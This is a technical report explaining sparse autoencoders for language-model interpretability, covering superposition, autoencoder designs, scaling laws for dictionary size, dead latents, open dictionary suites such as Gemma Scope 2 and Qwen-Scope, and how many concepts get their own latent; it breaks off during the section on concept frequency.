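# Scaling limits of sparse autoencoders and the automated labelling of what they find

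## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. That activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large fixed set, and many of the components correspond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder doesn't name the components, so researchers do this in a separate step, now mostly using other language models.

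A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the total so far and adds the result back in. Most sparse autoencoders take their input from the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open Meta model that *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses as a test case, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

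Inside a layer, each entry in such a list is the output of a neuron. Some neurons in image-recognition networks have a clear meaning, for instance a curve at a certain angle, but this is rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single entries in the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a linear transformation to such a representation, undo it in the weights that read the representation, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different entries.

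### Features as directions

If single entries carry no meaning, combinations of them might. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation with $D$ entries, $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, and $s_i$ for how strongly that feature is present in the text. The hypothesis is then

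$$\mathbf{x} = s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_m\mathbf{d}_m,$$

where $m$ is the number of features. The strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be a plain weighted sum.

The oldest evidence for linear representations comes from word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", but this pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They also describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Simple linear probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but predicted whether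 it held the current player's piece or the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A representation can therefore look non-linear merely because the researcher tested for the wrong feature.

Several language models place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is plainly true and nearly unfalsifiable. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. The case for sparse autoencoders depends on an intermediate claim, that enough of what matters in an activation is linear to make a list of directions worth having.

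### More features than dimensions

A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than its few thousand dimensions. The *superposition* hypothesis is that networks represent concepts with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $D$. However, they can interfere with each other, since a feature that is present will look like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once.

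Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The effect depended on a ReLU at the output, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

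A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use it with red, green and blue as the features. The three directions have length one and stand at 120 degrees to each other:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \mathbf{d}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

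A sparse autoencoder computes how much of a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results), then applying the ReLU.

| Features present | Activation | Dot products with $\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2, \mathbf{d}_3$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{d}_1$ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
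| $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3$ | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, it is read correctly, because its interference with the other readings is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, the right pair is picked out but at half strength, because each feature subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. When all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues observe that each activation has only one possible decomposition as long as at most two features are present, with positive strengths. The full strengths of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ can therefore be recovered from their sum, though not with dot products and a ReLU.

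*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\log m$ is enough to store $m$ features, if at most $k$ are present at once and they are read using only dot products. It also proves that no scheme can do much better. This many dimensions is enough because random directions then have pairwise overlaps below $\epsilon/k$, so $k$ features together disturb any reading by at most $\epsilon$. Since the requirement depends on $m$ only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling $k$ requires about four times as many dimensions. Slower, non-linear methods of reading the features need only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions.

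These theorems prove that superposition is possible, but only experiments can show whether a trained language model uses it. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models they had built to avoid superposition.

### The autoencoder

Suppose both hypotheses hold. A researcher can record activations for billions of tokens but knows neither the directions nor the strengths behind them. The task of finding both from the activations alone is known as dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximate way to do it. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take from Bricken and colleagues as their baseline, it consists of two steps:

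$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

The upper line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ (roughly the centre of all the activations) from the activation $\mathbf{x}$, then multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, a matrix with $n$ rows and $D$ columns, which gives one dot product per row. It then adds a threshold for each row, stored in $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$, and applies the ReLU. The result $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of $n$ strengths, most of them zero. Each of the $n$ units is a *latent*, and the full set is the *dictionary*. The dictionary size $n$ is normally several times larger than $D$.

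The lower line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, sums the results and adds the offset back to produce the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible on average over the recorded activations:

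$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The other term is the L1 penalty, where $\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$ is the sum of all the strengths and $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses, sets that sum's weight relative to the error. A low loss therefore requires a good reconstruction from few, small strengths. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could reproduce every activation exactly in endless meaningless ways. Bricken and colleagues also hold every decoder column at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match.

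The loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of an activation is the one in terms of the network's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) insist on treating a sparse, accurate description and the recovery of the network's features as separate achievements. Researchers can check latents against the features that generated the data in an artificial setting, but they have no known set of true features to check against in a language model.

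The encoder is also weak, as the 120-degree example shows. Suppose a dictionary has exactly the right three directions. For the encoder to give $\mathbf{d}_1$ a strength of 1 both when it is alone and when $\mathbf{d}_2$ joins it, the relevant row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ must be perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_2$, and likewise to $\mathbf{d}_3$. In two dimensions only a row of zeros is perpendicular to both, and a latent with a row of zeros has the same strength on every token. Training cannot fix this. Bricken and colleagues knew that stronger decomposition methods existed but preferred the weak one, partly because a transformer's own layers are built much like the encoder, so a more powerful method might find features that the model itself cannot use.

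### Fixing the number of active latents

The L1 penalty has a side effect. If one feature of strength $s$ is present and one latent has exactly its direction, the loss is $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=s-\lambda/2$. The best available answer is thus always too low. Gao and colleagues remove the penalty and control sparsity directly, with an encoder that computes all $n$ dot products, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

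$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The TopK autoencoder keeps the same decoder, but its loss is the squared error alone. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error, and the activation strengths no longer shrink. At equal sparsity, Gao and colleagues got better reconstructions with it than with the ReLU version, and the margin widened as the dictionaries grew.

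TopK uses the same number of latents, $k$, for every token, however much there is to describe. Later variants let the number vary between tokens. BatchTopK fixes only the total across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent's strength counts as zero. The variants are similar enough that one can be converted into another after training. The Llama dictionaries in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, were trained as TopK and run as JumpReLU. The choice of $k$ may matter more than the choice of variant, and nobody knows the right value for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an artificial test with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features at $k=20$ and 23.4% at $k=50$.

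### What researchers measure

*L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. In a TopK autoencoder it is simply $k$.

*Variance explained* is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces,

$$1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation and the sums run over many tokens. A dictionary that always answered with the mean would score zero, and a perfect one would score 1. When the 120-degree dictionary reads $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ at half strength, its reconstruction has the right direction and half the right length. The squared error is 0.25 against a squared length of 1, so on that activation, with a mean of zero, it explains 75%.

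Reconstruction quality and the number of active latents need to be read together, because allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier. Even together they can mislead. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent per token, by having one latent for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would have ideal scores but contain no information about how the network organises anything.

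A latent is *dead* if it never activates on a large sample of text, and *alive* otherwise. Under a ReLU, a latent whose dot product falls below its threshold on every token always outputs zero, so training has no signal to improve it. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never activated across 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. At intervals during training, they paused and redirected each dead latent toward an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. They saw up to 90% of latents die without any remedy, compared with 7% in their largest dictionary when they used these methods.

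Researchers usually call a latent dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens. This cut-off is a convention, and it would usually misclassify a latent for a rare concept that appears only once in 50 million tokens.

### Concept, feature, latent and label

An example from Bricken and colleagues illustrates the difference between a concept, a feature, a latent and a label, which are easily confused. The *concept* is Arabic script, which a person can recognise on a page without a network. The *feature* is the direction, if there is one, that the language model uses for Arabic script. The *latent* is unit 3450 of a particular dictionary, with its own direction and an activation strength on every token. The *label* is the phrase "Arabic script", which somebody attached to the latent after looking at the text that activates it.

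Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is only a quarter where the latent is barely active and 98% at the highest strengths. The latent does not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, which activates a different latent instead. When the model's vocabulary splits one letter into two tokens, the latent usually activates only on the later one. "Arabic script" is therefore a good short label, but not strictly accurate. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any label as a hypothesis to be tested on text that the label's author has not seen.

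It is harder to settle whether the latent matches a feature of the model, but Bricken and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it does. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, so it was using something along that direction. When they trained a second model from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it, they found a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's. Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed the latent, because at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

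Much of the literature blurs these terms. Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for what this report calls a latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, do the same, defining a feature as a single computed value and keeping "concept" for the property that a person would describe. Papers that report millions of features have usually counted latents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

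### From one layer to production models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model, with 512 neurons in the part they studied. One author rated the interpretability of latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not even guess at an interpretation. The ratings came from one person and a very small model, but those limitations would not easily explain so large a gap.

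It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. Bricken and colleagues warned that training the autoencoder might cost more than training the model. Within eight months, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Gao and colleagues soon followed with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Most everyday work uses far smaller dictionaries. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* uses about 32,000 latents both for GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and for a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. The Llama dictionary in *At the Edge of Understanding* has 65,536 latents.

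Three counts matter when judging a dictionary of any size, and they can differ widely. The first is the number of latents trained, $n$, which the researcher chooses in advance and which includes dead latents. The second is the number of concepts present, which depends on the language model. Nobody has measured it for a large model, and Bricken and colleagues concede that on some versions of the superposition hypothesis there may be no correct number. The third is the number of latents correctly labelled, meaning those whose short description predicts when they activate or what they do. It cannot exceed the number of live latents, so it is at most 3,928 for the 4,096-latent dictionary of 2023.

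## How reconstruction improves with dictionary size and compute

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers can plan training runs around it. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. They chose this location because they expected to find abstract features there, and because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the activations inside a layer, so training takes less compute.

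The three dictionaries are ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder column, which serves the same purpose as fixing the columns at length one. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. These bounds apply to all three sizes, so they don't show how much better the 34M dictionary was than the 1M one.

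### What more compute buys

The matrices used in each training step grow with the number of latents, so the compute for a run is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps. The same compute budget can therefore train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and recorded the lowest loss for each budget. That loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so multiplying the compute by a given factor cut the loss by about the same proportion each time. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the latents growing somewhat faster. They used this analysis to decide how long to train the 34M dictionary.

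Gao and colleagues did a similar analysis for TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 and published the fitted formula. Let $C$ be the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. The share of variance left unexplained is then

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

The formula predicts that unexplained variance falls slowly with compute, from 41% at a billionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to 24% at a hundred-thousandth, which is 10,000 times as much. Halving the part above 9% takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. An autoencoder that used as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining ($C=1$) would still leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained, though this figure is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

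Gao and colleagues call this way of comparing autoencoders "arguably unprincipled". People train a language model for its predictions, which the loss measures directly, but they train an autoencoder for its latents, and having more latents makes a low error easier to reach. They therefore also trained autoencoders to convergence, the point where further training barely helps, and fitted a law for the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$. With rounded coefficients, it is

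$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

Evaluating the formula gives these shares of unexplained variance:

| Latents $n$ | $k=32$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 47% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The fit covers dictionaries with tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of latents, so the last three rows are extrapolations. It holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. At 32,768 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduces the error about as much as making the dictionary nine times larger. The same increase in $k$ changes the exponent on $n$ from −0.16 to −0.22, so adding latents reduces the error more when more of them can be active at once.

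For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so total compute grew as $n^{1.65}$ and doubling the dictionary roughly tripled it. Very large dictionaries must need more tokens than this trend predicts. When $k$ is fixed, the average latent is active on a share $k/n$ of tokens, or about one in 500,000 for $k=32$ and 16 million latents. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, each latent is active on fewer and fewer training tokens. Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend has to break at some point. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same $k$, and that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

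### The part that does not shrink

Both formulas include a term that remains even with unlimited compute or latents. Gao and colleagues did not expect one, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything, but their fits were substantially worse without it. They suggest that activations mix more and less structured components, with pure noise at one extreme. To test the noise case, they trained autoencoders on random 768-dimensional data. The error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. It is hard to distinguish such a slow decline from a constant over a limited range.

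The size of the constant is uncertain too. It is 0.09 in the compute law but at least 0.16 in the joint law for every $k$ from 32 to 512, so it is better treated as a sign that progress slows down than as a measured amount of noise. Features that aren't single directions, such as the circle of weekdays, could also alter the trend. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies that case.

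### Dead latents in large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues paid for many latents that they could not use. They and Gao and colleagues both used the 10-million-token cut-off, so the numbers are roughly comparable:

| Dictionary | Latents trained | Dead | Alive, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
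| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4, 16M | about 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Enlarging the Claude dictionary from 4M to 34M added 29 million latents, but fewer than a third of that number ended up alive. The GPT-4 dictionary is half the size of the 34M Claude dictionary but has more live latents.

The difference probably comes mostly from Gao and colleagues' two remedies for dead latents. One of them is the extra loss term, called the auxiliary loss. On each activation, the main autoencoder leaves an error $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The method takes the dead latents with the largest dot products, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to approximate that error as $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. It then adds $\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$ to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This takes only about 10% more compute, because the compute-heavy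 dot products are already available.

A low share of dead latents means that most of the dictionary is in use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that further evaluation is needed to establish that the live latents correspond to the model's features.

### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Variance explained weights all errors of the same size equally, but some affect the language model's predictions much more than others. A more direct test is to replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how much its next-token loss rises. When Gao and colleagues did this with the 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

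An older metric, used by Bricken and colleagues among others, makes the same result look much better. It compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, and the 16-million-latent dictionary scores 98.2%. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. The comparison with pretraining compute is more informative because it shows a large loss from reconstructing a single layer, equivalent to 90% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

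The result applies to a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and to passages of 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens, but they explain in an appendix that they ran out of compute before it converged, so a longer run would have lowered the error somewhat.

In the GPT-2 experiments, reconstruction error predicted the damage to the model well when only dictionary size varied, but poorly across positions in the text. The first token of a passage had an unusually low relative error, yet replacing its activation did more harm than replacing later ones. Its activation vector is often more than ten times as long as the others and seems to serve mainly as a default target for attention, the mechanism by which later tokens draw information from earlier ones. A small relative error there can therefore disrupt the processing of many other tokens.

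### Why lower loss is only a proxy

A dictionary is meant to provide latents that people can understand and that reflect what the model is doing. Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard measure of this. They used the training loss instead because, at their chosen penalty, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead or degenerate ones. They had little confidence that it was the best measure to optimise.

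Some evidence supports the proxy. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could predict the answers in 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review was positive. They also tested whether simple word patterns could predict when a latent activates, and whether removing a latent changed only a few of the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests.

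Raising $k$, the number of active latents, had a less consistent effect. It made the latents harder to describe with word patterns but improved the other two measures up to a point. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, these trends no longer held at $k=512$. Many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and the autoencoder had begun to resemble a list of the directions with the most variance.

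*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models. On the 1-billion-parameter model, using more latents or allowing more of them to be active improved reconstruction but had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar result for a change in autoencoder design. The new autoencoder reconstructed better than its baseline, but people who didn't know which latents came from which autoencoder found the two sets about equally interpretable.

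Even as a measure of reconstruction, variance explained can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few enormous entries, often on the first token, dominate the activations. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct this one direction almost perfectly and get an excellent score while doing much worse on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and its own error is negligible, then

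$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}.$$

For Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9%, and the two shares differ by a factor of about 890. The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the rest fell by about a third for this model and by less than 5% for the others they tested.

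These dictionaries were small, with only four latents per dimension, but the problem also affects public ones. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance is about twice as large outside the dominant direction as it is overall. The problem is probably less severe in the GPT-4 scaling laws, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one before training, which reduces the influence of the first token. Variance explained is still a poor basis for comparing dictionaries from different models or from groups that prepare activations differently.

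Delisle and Tan also cite SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders that covers concept detection, the separation of related concepts, and automated interpretability. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve scores on these tests. The scaling laws predict the loss for a given training budget well, but they are much less reliable for predicting how useful the latents will be.

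### Cheaper ways to train

Most of the compute in a large autoencoder goes to the encoder. With 16 million latents and activations of 4,096 entries, the encoder matrix has 69 billion entries, and finding which latents are active on a token uses all of them. The decoder matrix is just as large, but at $k=32$ only 32 of its columns are used for any one token. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the multiplications by zero, which can reduce compute by up to a factor of six. The encoder's dot products still had to be computed, and the researchers still had to split the 16-million-latent autoencoder into 512 parts to train it.

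*Mixture-of-experts* designs reduce this remaining computation. A Switch autoencoder consists of several smaller autoencoders, the experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. With 32 equal experts, the encoder computes about one thirty-second as many dot products per token for the same total number of latents. Memory use stays the same because all the experts must be stored. However, experts cannot share latents. If Arabic script occurs in activations that go to five experts, each needs its own latent for it, and an ordinary dictionary could use the duplicate latents for other features. A Switch dictionary should therefore reconstruct less well than an ordinary one with the same number of latents, though it can do better for the same compute. Gao and colleagues suggested combining mixture-of-experts with autoencoders as a promising way to reach much larger dictionaries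 but did not try it.

Other methods save work across layers. Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each layer, even though neighbouring layers have similar residual streams because each layer only adds to the running total. *Layer-wise transfer* starts training a layer's dictionary from the finished dictionary of a neighbouring layer. This saves training steps, but the new dictionary may keep latents that suit the old layer better. Group-SAE trains one dictionary for a group of similar layers, so four layers can need one training run instead of four. The shared directions are a compromise, however, and may obscure what changes from one layer to the next. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that comparisons still have to establish how much of each layer's structure survives such sharing.

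McDougall and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when training *crosscoders*, which are autoencoders that use one set of latents for activations from several layers. To save time, they started training from finished single-layer dictionaries. Joining the dictionaries produced many redundant latents, because the same concept had a latent in each layer. They solved this by going through the layers in order and excluding, for each latent they selected, the most similar latents in later layers. Many of the directions changed only moderately during the rest of training, so the single-layer dictionaries were a good starting point.

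*Matryoshka* dictionaries, which take their name from the nested Russian dolls, pursue a different kind of economy. They order the latents and require the beginning of the list to work as a smaller dictionary in its own right. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the loss adds up the errors for several sizes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}\|_2^2 + \text{a sparsity penalty}.$$

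If $M$ contains 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, one training run produces dictionaries of all three sizes. Each step takes slightly more compute than in an ordinary run of the largest size, but the smaller dictionaries don't need separate runs. The early latents have to work at every size, which limits how well the full dictionary can reconstruct activations. Researchers accept this mainly because the early latents tend to stay general. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reducing feature absorption as the reason for using the method. Absorption happens when a narrow latent takes over some of the cases that a broader latent should cover, so the broader one fails to activate on them.

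### The open suites of 2025 and 2026

Most researchers cannot afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a large model, so they use published collections. Two of the main recent ones are Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
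| Layers | All | All |
| Activations used | Residual stream, attention outputs, and outputs of the feed-forward part of each layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per dictionary | 16,000 or 256,000 in every layer; up to 1 million at four layers | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Active latents | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Type | JumpReLU | TopK |

McDougall and colleagues provide their million-latent single-layer dictionaries only for the residual stream. They also release crosscoders with up to a million latents, and *transcoders*, which predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input instead of reproducing the input. Every dictionary has a second version, fine-tuned for the Gemma model that follows instructions. They made these by training the base model's dictionaries further on conversations, which was quicker than starting again.

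*Qwen-Scope* gives most of its models dictionaries with 16 latents per dimension. For two mixture-of-experts language models, it also includes dictionaries with 64 per dimension, to capture finer distinctions. The Qwen team used the auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues and reported a negligible number of dead latents in almost all the dictionaries. They also excluded activations of extreme length from the training data. Most of these activations came from two of the models, often from the first token. Six of the seven language models are base models, which have not been trained to hold conversations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds to the coverage of instruction-following models with a suite of autoencoders for Qwen3, which were trained on public text.

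Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cover many layers with fairly small dictionaries. Qwen-Scope contains 544 dictionaries, counting each layer and sparsity setting separately. Together they have about 37 million latents, only slightly more than the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which covers a single layer. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are about 1/32 the size of that Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

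As of December 2026, no published dictionary appears to exceed 34 million latents, although companies may have trained larger ones privately. Language models have grown much more than the dictionaries. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer took about six hours on ten machines with eight processors each, and the compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire did not say how many latents the autoencoder had.

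## How many concepts have no latent of their own

To find out which concepts are missing from a dictionary, a researcher has to look for a latent for each concept on a list, because reconstruction error doesn't show which ones are missing. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet with families of concepts that are easy to list, such as chemical elements and London boroughs.

### Checking a list of names

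For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet label the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any label identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a match for Feynman, but one with "especially" in place of "such as" just barely did.

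Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents in their 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 had none.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Hundreds of latents can be active on one token, and a borough's latent would go uncounted if it ranked sixth or lower, had a bad label, or needed a longer passage to activate. But the rater accepted latents for part of a concept, so a latent for one neighbourhood could count for its whole borough. The coverage of place names may also not be typical of concepts such as sarcasm or hesitation, for which nobody can write a similar checklist.

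### The frequency rule

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, with common concepts gaining latents before rare ones. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept could be expressed by a single word with little ambiguity, and the selection included both very common and very rare concepts. Elements mentioned often in text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

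In each of the three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had a latent followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of its frequency. The curve crossed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. That is a little rarer than one token in a million for the 1M dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the 4M dictionary and one in 12 million for the 34M dictionary. The crossing point was similar in all four categories. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

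They suggest, tentatively, that the rule may have to do with Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the second most frequent item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If $f_1$ is the frequency of the most common concept, the concept at rank $r$ has frequency

$$f_r = \frac{f_1}{r}.$$

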